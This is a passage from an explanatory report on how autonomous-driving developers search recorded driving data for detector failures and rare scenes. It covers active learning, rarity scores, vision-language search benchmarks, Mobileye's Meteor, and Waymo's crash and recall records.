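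The larger problem is that the rules use the same features as the forest. The test shows that the forest can find extreme values and odd combinations of those features, not that it can find perception errors. A pedestrian the detector missed doesn't affect the time-to-collision with detected vehicles. One of the rules is more promising, because it looks for severe rain on a road the car classified as dry. At least one of those two outputs is probably wrong, whatever their confidence.

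### NVIDIA's night-time images

Developers mostly use these scores for active learning, in which a model helps select the data that people label for its next round of training. *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues, 2020) compared active learning with selection by experts at the chip company NVIDIA for improving the detection of people and bicycles at night. The existing detector had trained on about 850,000 images, few of which showed either at night.

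They started with two million unlabelled night images. An ensemble of eight detectors gave each image a score, and the researchers selected the 19,000 highest-scoring ones. Experts separately chose another 19,000. The researchers used 90% of each set for training and 10% for testing, and repeated this with three different splits. The table gives the improvement over the existing detector in average precision:

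| Object | Test images from both sets: automatic | Test images from both sets: experts | Experts' test images only: automatic | Experts' test images only: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | +5.9% | +1.4% | +3.2% | +2.3% |
| Person | +3.3% | +0.7% | +1.4% | +1.3% |
| Car | +1.1% | +0.6% | +0.3% | +0.6% |

The paper's text gives the experts' improvement for people as 1.1%, not 0.7%. The automatic selection looks about four times as good as the experts' when half the test images come from the same automatic search. On the experts' images, it has a modest advantage for bicycles and almost none for people. Neither set is a random sample of night driving, so the true advantage is unclear. Still, the automatic selection matched the experts without having people look through two million images, which is useful.

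In a separate experiment, Haussmann and colleagues compared active learning with random selection, starting with 100,000 labelled images and adding 200,000 in each of three rounds. After the first round, average precision was 70.9 with active learning and 67.7 with random selection. After the third, when both selections included most of the available images, the scores were 69.5 and 69.2. The best result, 73.2, came when images that already had labels could be selected again, so that the detector trained on difficult ones more than once. This used 402,000 different images and beat training on the whole dataset, which gave 69.0.

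Uncertain images also tend to be crowded, so they cost more to label. In one comparison, the data chosen by mutual information contained 4.77 million boxes, while randomly selected data contained 3.70 million. The extra labeling can cancel out the benefit of selecting uncertain images. *Box-Level Class-Balanced Sampling for Active Object Detection* (2025) measured the labeling budget in boxes and found that leading methods for selecting whole images did no better than random selection with Faster R-CNN. That test used everyday photographs, but *IDEAL-M3D* (2025) describes the same mismatch between counting the budget in images and counting it in objects for camera-based 3D detection.

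Haussmann and colleagues measured how much the detector improved, not how many of the selected images contained an error. Lakkaraju and colleagues argue that active learning can't find confident errors because the model's output doesn't reveal them. That is true of a single model's confidence, but an ensemble can expose an error that only some of its members make. NVIDIA's method also examines the probabilities at every position in the image, so it can flag a missed pedestrian who never got a box, unless all eight detectors give that position a probability near zero.

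### Waymo's rare vehicles

Waymo's experiment tested rarity directly. Jiang and colleagues trained a lidar detector on 10% of the company's public training data and hid the labels for the rest. They ran the detector on the unlabelled part and extracted the features inside each box it produced. A normalising flow, a network that can calculate the density of complicated data, then gave each object a rarity score:

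$$r=-\ln p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the density of training examples around the object's features $x$. An object scores 6.9 higher than another if the density around its features is a thousand times lower.

The labelling budget was 1,268 tracks, about 3% of the unlabelled ones. Vehicles longer than 7 metres stood in for rare objects. They made up 2.6% of randomly chosen tracks, 13.7% of the tracks on which five detectors disagreed most, and 30.6% of the tracks with the highest rarity scores.

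Jiang and colleagues then removed objects that were merely hard to detect by keeping only those within 50 metres that had more than 200 lidar points. This raised the share of large vehicles from 13.7% to 24.6% among objects selected by ensemble disagreement, and from 30.6% to 31.9% among those selected by rarity. Ensemble disagreement therefore contains a useful signal about rarity, but many distant or partly hidden objects obscure it.

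For the final comparison, people labelled the selected tracks and software labelled the rest. Average precision for large vehicles was 0.436 with no extra human labels and 0.571 with them, a 31% improvement. A detector trained on human labels for everything reached 0.602, and doubling the labelling budget to 6% closed the remaining gap.

Jiang and colleagues also used the hidden labels to select tracks that the detector had got wrong or scored low. Retraining on these tracks gave an average precision of 0.865 for all vehicles, worse than the 0.873 from random tracks. The two ways of selecting rare objects gave 0.882 and 0.886. Many of the errors involved objects that were hidden or far away, so labelling them taught the detector little. Finding more errors therefore doesn't necessarily make a better training set, but developers still need to find them to measure how often a detector fails.

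The experiment doesn't show that rarity scores find confident errors. Large vehicles made up at most 4% of vehicles in the dataset, which makes them thousands of times more common than a failure that occurs once in 100,000 frames. The score also requires a box, so it can't flag an object that the detector missed completely.

### Rare scenes and harmless scenes

The best argument for rarity scores is that they don't depend on confidence. If three models each give the person with the wardrobe box a 0.95 probability of being a rubbish bin, the mutual information is zero, but the person's features may be far from those of the rubbish bins in the training data. Some evidence suggests that this helps. When Jiang and colleagues sorted labelled vehicles by rarity, the detectors missed a larger share of the rare ones.

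However, a network that makes a confident error may also have discarded the information that would reveal it. Lakkaraju and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates dogs from cats by colour. If its features record little except colour, a white dog has almost the same features as a white cat and will get an ordinary density score. Features from a different network might avoid this problem, but only if they capture the difference that the first network discarded.

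The other objection is that most rare scenes are harmless, like the strange object far from the road that Rahmani and colleagues mention. Suppose a search flags the rarest 1% of frames, and failures are ten times as common in those frames as in the whole recording. If 1 frame in 100,000 contains a failure, the search will find 10% of the failures, and 9,999 of every 10,000 frames it flags will contain none.

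Developers can filter the rare scenes for danger, but some filters could miss dangerous detector errors. *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of unusual driving scenes, rates rarity and safety separately and lowers a scene's score if an important object doesn't affect what the car does. If a car fails to slow for a pedestrian because its detector missed them, a rule like this could lower that scene's score.

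## What do vision-language models add to the search?

A rarity score can rank a clip highly, but a reviewer has to watch the clip to learn what is unusual about it. A vision-language model processes images or video together with text, so it can describe a clip or find clips that fit a description. A developer can search for "people carrying furniture across the road" even if no detector has a class for furniture. Because the model works from the images, the search can also return a pedestrian that the car's own detector missed.

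### Searching with a sentence

The simplest version relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of an image or a text. CLIP, a widely used model, has one network for images and one for text. In training, the two networks learned to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings, and to give mismatched pairs different ones. A developer runs the image network over the recordings once and stores the results. For each search, the text network turns the query into an embedding $q$, and software compares it with the embedding $c$ of every clip:

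$$\text{similarity}=\frac{q\cdot c}{\|q\|\,\|c\|}$$

The result is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The comparison takes very little computation, so a developer can try a new query on years of old footage, but only footage that the cars' triggers saved.

A clip's embedding is often the average of the embeddings of several frames, which can hide a brief event. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. The query is (0, 1), a frame of empty road is (1, 0), and a frame that shows the person with the wardrobe box is (0.6, 0.8). That frame alone has a similarity of 0.8 to the query. If the clip also contains four empty frames, the average is (0.92, 0.16) and the similarity drops to 0.17.

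Mobileye's index for its failure-finding tool, Meteor, partly avoids this problem. According to Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, the index stores separate embeddings for clips, frames and individual objects. For each clip, a vision-language model writes a description of about 120 words, scores visibility, rarity and complexity, and records categories such as weather and road layout. An engineer can limit a search to night-time clips with a rarity score above 6, for example.

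A match shows only that the scene fits the text query. The detector may have handled the scene correctly, so someone still has to compare the clip with the log.

### The RefAV benchmark

*RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2026) tests how well software can search driving data by description. It pairs 10,000 queries with 1,000 recordings of 15 to 20 seconds from Argoverse 2, a public driving dataset. One query is for a vehicle that turns left through the recording car's path in the rain. The software must decide whether this happens in a recording, find when it starts and ends, and output the vehicle's track in three dimensions.

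The main score, HOTA-Temporal, runs from 0 to 100. It combines how accurately a method detects the right objects with how well it links them from frame to frame, and it counts only the moments that the query describes. The table shows results with tracks from an automatic tracker:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Return every object of the class named in the query | 19.2 |
| Compare each object's image embedding with the query | 17.2 |
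| Write a caption for each object and compare it with the query | 20.2 |
| Give GPT-5 the tracks and map, and ask which objects match | 37.2 |
| Have a language model write a search program (RefProg) | 50.1 |
| Best entry in the 2025 competition | 53.4 |

Searching with image embeddings did worse than searching by the object's class alone. Each embedding came from a cropped picture of one object at one moment, which can't show whether a car is cutting in or whom a pedestrian is walking in front of.

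Davidson and colleagues' method, RefProg, relies mostly on movement. They wrote a library of small functions, such as "turning", "accelerating" and "near", which a language model combines into a program for each query. To find a vehicle ahead with a jaywalking pedestrian crossing its path, the program searches for a vehicle in front of the car, then for a pedestrian who crosses that vehicle's path away from a crosswalk. The program runs on the tracks and returns a list of matching objects.

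The benchmark favours this approach, because Davidson and colleagues produced most of the queries in a similar way. A language model combined 28 such functions into programs and described each program in words. The researchers then ran the programs on human-labelled tracks and spent about 200 hours checking and correcting them. One common mistake was to reverse a relationship, so that a program meant to find the bicycles in front of a car returned the car behind them. Another was to define a relationship too loosely, so that a program for "car following a bicyclist" also matched cars and cyclists travelling in opposite directions.

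With human-labelled tracks, RefProg scored 64.8 instead of 50.1, so tracker errors lowered its score by about 15 points. This dependence matters a lot for finding perception errors, because RefProg can return a pedestrian only if the tracker has found that pedestrian. It therefore loses most of the independence that made searching the images attractive. The tracker runs offline and may find people whom the car's detector missed, but if both miss the person with the wardrobe box, RefProg can't return that person, however the query is worded.

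### Harder queries in 2026

The organisers raised the number of visual events from 120 to 600 for the 2026 competition, according to the *RefAV* page on GitHub. *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (Deng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that RefProg scored only 26.3 on the new test and the winning team 38.5. The organisers made other changes too, so the scores aren't comparable with those from 2025, but queries that depend on appearance are a likely reason the scores fell.

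The third-placed system, described in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), used a vision-language model to fill this gap. It added functions for what tracks don't contain, such as the state of a traffic light, the road surface, or whether someone is carrying something. To check a candidate, the software draws a box around the object on the full camera image and queries the model about that object. These functions, together with changes that made the movement functions less sensitive to noisy tracks, raised the score on a separate validation set from 24.0 to 31.5, the largest gain from any part of the system.

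These functions could identify a person with a wardrobe box, but only if the tracker has already drawn a bounding box around the person. AutoMine also uses the vision-language model to delete bounding boxes that the model classifies as false. That step could delete the bounding box around a real person who is hard to recognise.

Wording caused many of the remaining errors. When Cao, Zhao and colleagues used a language model to rephrase queries, they had to rule out replacing "passing" with "overtaking" or "stopped" with "parked", because the words in each pair can differ in meaning. They also ran every program on real recordings and gave the model a summary of the results. The summaries helped the model detect reversed relationships and thresholds so strict that the program found nothing.

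Deng and colleagues used a vision-language model as a final filter. The model classified the frames as "yes" or "no" according to whether the described event had happened, and the software discarded any result marked "no". Their system came eleventh with a score of 27.9, but they don't report the filter's effect separately. Such a filter can remove false alarms, but it can't recover an event that the program missed, and it will discard a real event that the model fails to recognise.

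False alarms would be a serious problem outside the competition. AutoMine had the best score for deciding which frames contain the described event, a balanced accuracy of 77.2%. This is the average of the share of matching frames it found and the share of other frames it rejected. If both were 77.2%, and the event occurred in 1 frame in 10,000, only about 1 in 3,000 flagged frames would contain it, roughly three times the rate among randomly chosen frames. Ordinary footage may be easier to reject than the competition's recordings. However, the organisers score each query at whichever of ten confidence thresholds gives the best tracking result, and a developer without labels couldn't identify that threshold.

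### Filtering the images first

*SMc2f* (Chen and Greer, 2026) returns to image embeddings but uses them for the easier task of narrowing the search. It divides each 15-second recording into overlapping three-second windows and uses CLIP to compare each window with the query. It keeps the five best windows and discards tracks that don't overlap them. A language model then writes a search program, guided by ten similar queries that already have correct programs. Finally, a network trained on matching pairs of tracks and descriptions removes poor matches.

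Chen and Greer's own run of RefProg scored 40.2 on the validation recordings. The score rose to 48.3 with the CLIP filter, 51.3 with the example programs and 53.1 with the final network. The filter made the biggest difference, even though embeddings had done badly in *RefAV*. Its task, choosing a few promising seconds, is much easier than choosing the right object. But the 40.2 baseline is well below the 50.1 that Davidson and colleagues reported, so some of the apparent 13-point gain may depend on the setup.

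The filter always keeps the top five windows, so it can't reject a recording in which nothing relevant happens. Later stages can't recover the windows it drops, and one of those could easily show a pedestrian who is visible for half a second at dusk.

Searching one recording for one query took 21 to 24 seconds on a single graphics card, compared with 42 to 45 for RefProg, but this is still longer than the recording itself. At 24.4 seconds each, the 240,000 recordings in 1,000 hours of driving would take about 68 days to search. A developer could spread the work over many machines, and would need to write the program only once per query. Even so, the 2025 version of *RefAV* described RefProg as too slow for real-world use. A practical solution is to search the stored embeddings first and run the slow steps only on the best matches, provided that the first search doesn't miss the rare cases.

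### Rating clips for difficulty

A developer can also ask a model to rate every clip, without first deciding what to look for. For *nuReasoning*, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the driverless-car company Motional cut driving logs into 30-second clips. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the front-camera video to rate each clip from 1 (ordinary driving) to 10 (very challenging or rare situations). It also assigned each clip a type, such as roadworks or poor visibility. Experts reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 81.7% of them.

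This precision is high, but the researchers don't report checking the clips that scored below 5, so the recall is unknown. *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* (Kannan, 2026) says the final dataset has 20,000 clips from 10,000 hours of driving. If Gemini rated all of those hours, it rated 1.2 million clips, of which experts reviewed only about 24,500. If 1% of the rest were also valid edge cases, Gemini would have missed nearly 12,000, and its recall would be about 63%. Auditing a few thousand low-rated clips would give a useful estimate of recall, because the situations in this dataset are much more common than failures that occur once in 100,000 frames.

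Waymo combined rules with a vision-language model. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) selected 4,021 segments of 20 seconds for testing systems that go directly from camera images to a driving path. Most of the criteria are rules that use labels Waymo's software had already produced for objects, tracks, maps and predicted movements. These rules can find, for example, a group of cyclists near the car or a vehicle that cuts into the car's lane. Gemini, the vision-language model, searched separately for unusual objects.

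In a case study, this search reduced 6.39 million miles of driving to 6,888. Reviewers kept 30% of those, or about 0.03% of the total. That figure is the share that the search found and reviewers accepted, though Xu and colleagues present it as the frequency of such scenarios in daily driving. If the software never labelled a pedestrian, a rule about pedestrians couldn't match, and that drive would count as ordinary. The Gemini search could find the pedestrian in the images, but only if the query described something unusual about the scene.

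To compare datasets, Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the rarity of each scene from 0 to 100. *WOD-E2E* scored highest, with an average of about 93 for the rarest tenth of its scenes. This supports the way its scenes were selected, although a Gemini model had also chosen some of them.

### When the car doesn't react

*nuReasoning* includes an unusual object or event only if it made the car change its behaviour, for instance by braking, yielding or changing lanes. This rule suits a dataset about driving decisions because it removes thousands of clips in which something odd happens on the pavement and nobody needs to respond. But it is seriously flawed as a way to find perception errors, because it also excludes the clip if the detector misses the person with the wardrobe box and the car keeps its speed.

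How much the rule loses depends on whether a human was driving. Kannan describes the source as human driving logs. A human who notices a pedestrian will slow down even if a detector misses them, so the rule keeps the clip, which can still expose the detector's error. The rule would then mainly discard hazards that the human also failed to notice. If a developer used logs from driverless cars, the same rule would systematically discard the cases in which the car carried on because it had detected nothing.

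*WOD-E2E* includes both human and automated driving, and one of its labelling steps has a similar bias. People mark a critical moment in each segment and are told to choose a frame in which the car has already begun to respond, but there is no such frame if the car never responds.

A better rule for finding errors would flag clips in which a careful driver should have reacted but the car didn't. General-purpose models may not be good enough to make that judgment yet. In *nuReasoning*'s tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 38.3% of multiple-choice questions about the consequences of alternative actions. On questions about an object's coordinates, its answer was close enough only 2.4% of the time. Training on similar questions raised the score of Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller open model, from 47.5% to 83.3% on the questions about alternative actions. A developer might therefore need a specially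 trained model to judge whether a pedestrian was close enough to matter.

### Grouping failures by cause

A vision-language model can help explain failures that a developer has already collected. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) starts with recordings in which the moment of failure is known. The software moves backwards and forwards from that moment and keeps a frame only if its CLIP embedding differs enough from that of the last frame kept. Gemini 2.5 Pro then suggests a cause based on the selected frames. A second model sorts the suggested causes into named groups several times, using differently worded instructions, and merges the results into one list.

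The researchers tried this on 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses from human-driven cars. The software's groups included rear-end collisions, right-of-way violations at junctions, unsafe lane changes and poor visibility. They closely matched an existing US government classification of crashes. Nobody had given the software these categories, so the match is evidence that it can organise a large collection sensibly.

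The list also helped predict crashes. A model that monitored new driving videos for signs of danger had an F1 score of 77.9% on a different crash dataset when its instructions included the groups, and 69.6% when they didn't. In another test, a robot steering through offices failed in 46% of sampled runs. Its failure rate fell to 18% after retraining on extra examples of its known weaknesses, and to 34% after retraining on the same amount of evenly collected data. This result doesn't show how much a car would improve.

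These explanations are less informative about perception errors. The label "rear-end collision" doesn't identify the cause. A car can hit the vehicle ahead because its detector missed it, because its planner left too small a gap, or because its brakes were weak. The dashcam videos contain no detector outputs that could separate these causes. Gupta and colleagues warn that vision-language models may give plausible but incorrect explanations. They used another language model to judge whether Gemini's explanations of kitchen-robot recordings agreed with those of experts, and found agreement in 76% of simulated cases but only 57% of real ones.

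### How Meteor tests an explanation

Mobileye's Meteor adds a test to the explanation. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe how it works, using pedestrians as an example:

1. The driving system's current model makes an error on a labelled training example, such as a partly hidden person.
2. Meteor proposes a cause. In the example, the model seems to need a visible head, torso and legs, so it gives too low a score to people with one of these hidden.
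3. It turns the proposed cause into text queries, such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood".
4. It retrieves matching clips from Mobileye's recordings, ranks them again and keeps the most informative.
5. It runs the current model on these clips. If the loss (the size of the model's error) is significantly higher than average, Meteor accepts the proposed cause.
6. It adds the clips to the training data. Where there are too few real examples, a generative model produces more.

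Suppose the average loss is 0.10. If 200 clips of people whose legs are hidden have an average loss of 0.45, Meteor treats the weakness as real. If the clips average 0.11, the original failure was probably a fluke, such as an odd reflection or a wrong label.

The method could help find confident errors because neither the queries nor the test uses the model's confidence. Once Mobileye knows that the model missed a person behind a wardrobe box, it can use Meteor to look for many similar cases, including ones where the model's confidence didn't indicate a possible error.

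But it first needs that one known failure. In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's account, Meteor starts from errors on the training set, which Mobileye can identify because the data is labelled. A network usually makes fewer mistakes on examples it has trained on, so these errors may not include some weaknesses that appear on new roads. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes the first step more broadly, as finding failures across millions of hours of driving, but doesn't explain how Meteor would recognise a failure without a label.

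The test in step 5 also needs labels, because a loss measures how far a prediction is from the right answer. If another network labels the retrieved clips and also misses people with hidden legs, the loss will look normal and Meteor will reject a correct explanation.

A high loss can also have a cause other than hidden legs. People with hidden legs are often far away, in a crowd or behind parked cars, all of which make detection harder, so the retrieved clips would have an above-average loss even if the legs made no difference. A stricter test would compare these clips with clips of fully visible people at similar distances and in similar light.

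### Scenario boosting

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the objective behind Meteor "scenario boosting":

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{s\in\mathcal S}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim G(s)}\bigl[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\bigr]$$

Here $s$ is a scenario that someone can describe in words, and $G(s)$ supplies many variations of it, each with an input $x$ and a correct answer $y$. The model $f$ has parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ is its loss. For each scenario, the formula averages the loss over the variations. Meteor searches for the scenario with the highest average, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce that average. The two steps then repeat.

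The objective is meant for failures like the one with the motorcyclist lying in the road, which barely affect the average loss. Suppose people with hidden legs appear in 1 example in 10,000 and have a loss of 2, while everything else has a loss of 0.01. The average loss is then 0.0102. Eliminating the failure would lower the average by only 2%, but scenario boosting puts this failure first.

The name refers to boosting, an older technique that repeatedly trains on the examples a model got wrong. Boosting handles wrong labels badly because a mislabeled clip can have a very high loss indefinitely, and the technique will keep returning to it. Averaging the loss within a scenario reduces this risk. If one of 200 clips is mislabeled and has a loss of 5, and the rest each have a loss of 0.01, the average is only 0.035.

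Meteor needs scenarios that are neither too broad nor too specific, and the formula doesn't determine the right level of detail. The average for "pedestrian" would mask the people whose legs are hidden. "Pedestrian with a wardrobe box beside a white van at dusk" may match only one clip, which brings back the problem with wrong labels.

The highest-scoring scenario can also be one that training cannot fix, such as a pedestrian almost entirely hidden behind a van. In Waymo's experiment with rare vehicles, retraining on hidden or distant objects did little to improve the detector.

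Mobileye published both descriptions of Meteor, its own product, on 27 May 2026. Neither includes measured results, such as how many accepted explanations were correct, how many failures Meteor missed, or how much a retrained model improved. The examples show that the steps are plausible, but not that they find failures better than a search that uses less compute.

### Failures that are hard to describe

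Scenario boosting counts an error as reproducible only if Meteor can describe it, which excludes failures that recur for reasons that are hard to put into words. For example, a detector might miss people when a certain fabric pattern coincides with a certain camera exposure, in scenes that otherwise have nothing in common. A text search for "pedestrian at dusk" would return thousands of clips, most of which the detector handled correctly. Their average loss would be close to normal, so Meteor would reject "pedestrian at dusk" as an explanation.

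Searching with an example instead of a sentence could help, because a developer can retrieve the clips whose embeddings are closest to that of the missed pedestrian without naming what they share. This works only if the embedding contains the feature that caused the failure. CLIP learned from captions, and few captions mention fabric texture or exposure. An embedding of a camera image contains nothing about a fault in the lidar.

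The search model can have the same weakness as the detector. If it mistakes the person with the wardrobe box for a rubbish bin, its description will mention a bin, and a search for pedestrians may not return the clip. A second vision-language model may not solve this, since Zhang found that models from different families tend to ignore the same images. A driver's braking or a cluster of lidar points in the road would be more independent evidence, and a developer could use either to select clips before asking a model to describe them.

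## Have these methods made cars on the road safer?

The case for mining driving data depends on three claims: a search finds real failures, training on them stops the car from repeating them, and the car then crashes less. The first claim has the most support. In most of these searches, reviewers confirmed real errors among the flagged moments, although few studies measured how many errors the search missed. The second has less support. NVIDIA's and Waymo's selection experiments showed that a detector becomes more accurate when people label well-chosen data, but the researchers tested the detectors on stored recordings. The third is the hardest to test because a company changes many things about its cars at once.

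### Training on failures

In *World Engine* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues went beyond tests on stored recordings. They retrained a driving network on failures from driving logs and tested it on the road. Some of the researchers work at Huawei, and the largest test used Huawei's driver-assistance system.

They started with a network trained to imitate human drivers and had it plan a path for each logged scene. They flagged the scene if the path hit a labelled object or left the road. This check doesn't use the network's confidence, so it can find errors the network makes with high confidence. If the network misses the person with the wardrobe box and plans to drive straight on, its path will hit the labelled person. But this works only if the person is labelled, and the software that labelled Huawei's data may miss the person too.

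Software then rebuilt each flagged scene as a 3D simulation, and another network varied the traffic, for instance by making a neighbouring car cut in. The driving network practised in these simulations through reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for avoiding collisions, making progress and driving smoothly. A penalty for departing too far from its original behaviour helped it keep its ordinary driving skills.

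The public version of the test used nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives. The original network had trained on about 50,000 scenes and failed in 5,340 of them, from which the researchers generated 31,508 training frames. They compared several kinds of extra training on 288 difficult scenes from other recordings. Each test was a four-second simulation, and the network succeeded if it neither hit anything nor left the road:

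| Extra training | Successful scenes | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 |
| Ordinary recordings | 69.6% | 51.0 |
| Recordings of failures | 73.4% | 51.9 |
| Synthetic replays of failures | 87.2% | 32.5 |
| Simulated driving, without the traffic network | 78.0% | 56.7 |
| Simulated driving, with the traffic network | 88.9% | 47.7 |

Retraining the network on recordings of the failures raised its score for planning on fixed recordings from 47.1 to 59.2, but the network didn't succeed more often in these closed-loop simulations. Synthetic replays prevented many failures, but the car also made much less progress.

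The comparison doesn't separate the value of finding failures from the value of simulation, because no version was trained in simulations of ordinary scenes. The original network also failed fairly often, in about a tenth of its own training scenes, so the result may not apply to an error that occurs once in 100,000 frames.

Huawei's system had trained on more than 80,000 hours of driving. The researchers retrained it on one million generated clips mixed with five million ordinary ones. In simulations of 643 scenes where another vehicle cut in, collisions fell by 45.5%. In 1,206 other difficult scenes, collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 15.8%. In 10,986 scenes of ordinary driving, collisions with moving objects fell by 13.2%. The text gives these results only as percentages, so the 45.5% drop could mean a fall from 11 collisions to 6 or from 110 to 60.

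The retrained system drove about 200 km on Shanghai roads without a disengagement. The original needed one intervention, when it failed to slow for a vehicle merging into its lane. This is almost no evidence of a difference in safety. If the two versions were equally safe, a single intervention would have had a 50% chance of happening in the original. By the rule of three, the retrained system could still need an intervention as often as every 67 km.

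Developers would normally want to repeat the process as new failures appear. When Li and colleagues tried this with the smaller nuPlan network, several rounds of retraining tended to make its driving unstable. They suspect the network was too small to learn the corrections without disrupting what it already knew.

### Waymo's crash record

The best evidence about crashes comes from Waymo, whose cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). In June 2026, Waymo estimated that its cars had been in 47 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and 707 fewer with any injury, than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same places. Its September figure was 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious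 Crashes* (2026). If that percentage also applied in June, human drivers would have had about 50 serious crashes and Waymo two or three.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an independent review, supports the general picture. Its reporter read Waymo's reports to the regulator on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them. In 12 more, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction, and in a further 12 someone ran into a moving one, leaving six that fit none of these groups. When a Waymo did contribute to a crash, it had usually been too cautious. One stopped in a lane of a motorway near the Golden Gate Bridge, and an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

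A safety group disputes the comparison with humans because 45% of the crashes Waymo reports involved no passengers, according to The Verge Today. An empty car has nobody to injure, which lowers the injury rate without making the driving any better. This is a reasonable objection to the injury figures, but it doesn't affect the finding that other drivers caused most of the crashes.

### Why crash rates can't isolate the effect of mining

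Waymo's August 2026 lessons cover much more than mining. The company credits its combination of cameras, lidar and radar, its detailed maps, and a separate safety system that checks every path before the car follows it. It also relies on closed-loop simulation, arguing that finding every edge case on the road is impossible.

The lesson closest to edge-case mining concerns the Critic, an AI system that looks for bad driving in the millions of miles the fleet covers each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. Waymo warns that without such a system its driving software risks "grading its own homework". The description doesn't include the number of failures the Critic finds or misses.

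Waymo writes that its safety data validate the lessons, but those data reflect the combined effect of all the lessons, the company's choice of roads and weather, and the work of its remote staff. They therefore don't show whether the crash rate would be nearly the same without the Critic or much worse.

A controlled experiment would need two fleets on the same roads, with software that differed only in whether it had trained on mined failures. Waymo had 78 crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag in roughly 100 million miles. If the training prevented a fifth of such crashes, each fleet would have to drive about 450 million miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Waymo's cars now drive about 4 million miles a week, so the experiment would take all of them more than four years. It could take longer, because better perception can't prevent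 many of the crashes in which another driver hits a stopped Waymo.

### What the recall filings establish

Failures that a company already knows about test the second claim more directly, because they should stop if training on them works. Waymo and its Amazon-owned competitor Zoox have described several such failures in recall filings to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. The filings are short and the companies write them, but they often indicate whether the car missed something, misread it, or detected it and acted wrongly. Only the first two are perception errors.

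| Case | What happened | Perception error? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, school buses, autumn 2025 | The car yielded to the bus, then drove on because it judged that it was in the way | No |
| Waymo, school bus, January 2026 | The car stopped and asked a person, who gave the wrong answer | The person's, not the car's |
| Waymo, flooded road, April 2026 | The car detected the water, slowed and kept going | Probably not |
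| Waymo, closed motorway ramps, April 2026 | The cars didn't recognise the closure signs | Yes |
| Waymo, closed motorway lanes, May 2026 | The cars gave priority to avoiding other hazards, didn't recognise the roadworks, or both | Unclear |
| Zoox, fire scene, June 2026 | The car drove into a scene hidden by heavy smoke, which the software may fail to detect | Yes |

### School buses in Austin

Waymo's cars are designed not to block buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release in August 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove past the extended stop arm. To catch this failure in advance, Waymo would have had to run the new software on stored or simulated scenes with school buses. A search of older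 logs wouldn't have found it, because the cars hadn't behaved this way before the release, and neither would a search for missed objects.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of the failure on 22 September, although the police hadn't issued a citation. Engineers identified the cause in October, and by 17 November every affected car had an update. Waymo then filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

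In January 2026, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least two dozen violations in Austin, including at least four since the update. The school district had also provided seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. A district official told School Transportation News that another two or three violations followed.

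At least one of the later violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from federal crash investigators, describes a Waymo that stopped for a bus on 12 January and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

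The car correctly requested remote assistance, so this wasn't a confident error. The incident also shows a risk in using such requests to find edge cases. If a developer treated the remote assistant's answer as ground truth, this clip would train the network to classify a bus with flashing lights and an extended stop arm as having no active signals.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said all affected vehicles had the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can illegally pass a school bus without getting a citation.

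### Floods and closed motorways

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected that the water might be too deep to cross, and drove on at a lower speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The filing describes the defect as slowing without stopping, though the car may have misjudged the depth, which would be a perception error. Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars off fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This can prevent a repeat without improving how the software handles floodwater.

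The failure to recognise closed motorways is a better example of a perception failure that recurred. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers six events in Phoenix in which Waymos drove past ramp closure signs they hadn't recognised, and an incident near San Francisco in which seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes. By the end of June, Waymo had installed software that was better at recognising roadworks and gave them higher priority.

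*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that eight more incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, and within days three more cars entered coned-off lanes. Waymo had a large fleet and thousands of hours of recordings, but still didn't eliminate a known failure in two attempts. It filed another recall and, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, stopped all motorway trips until its cars can handle closed lanes.

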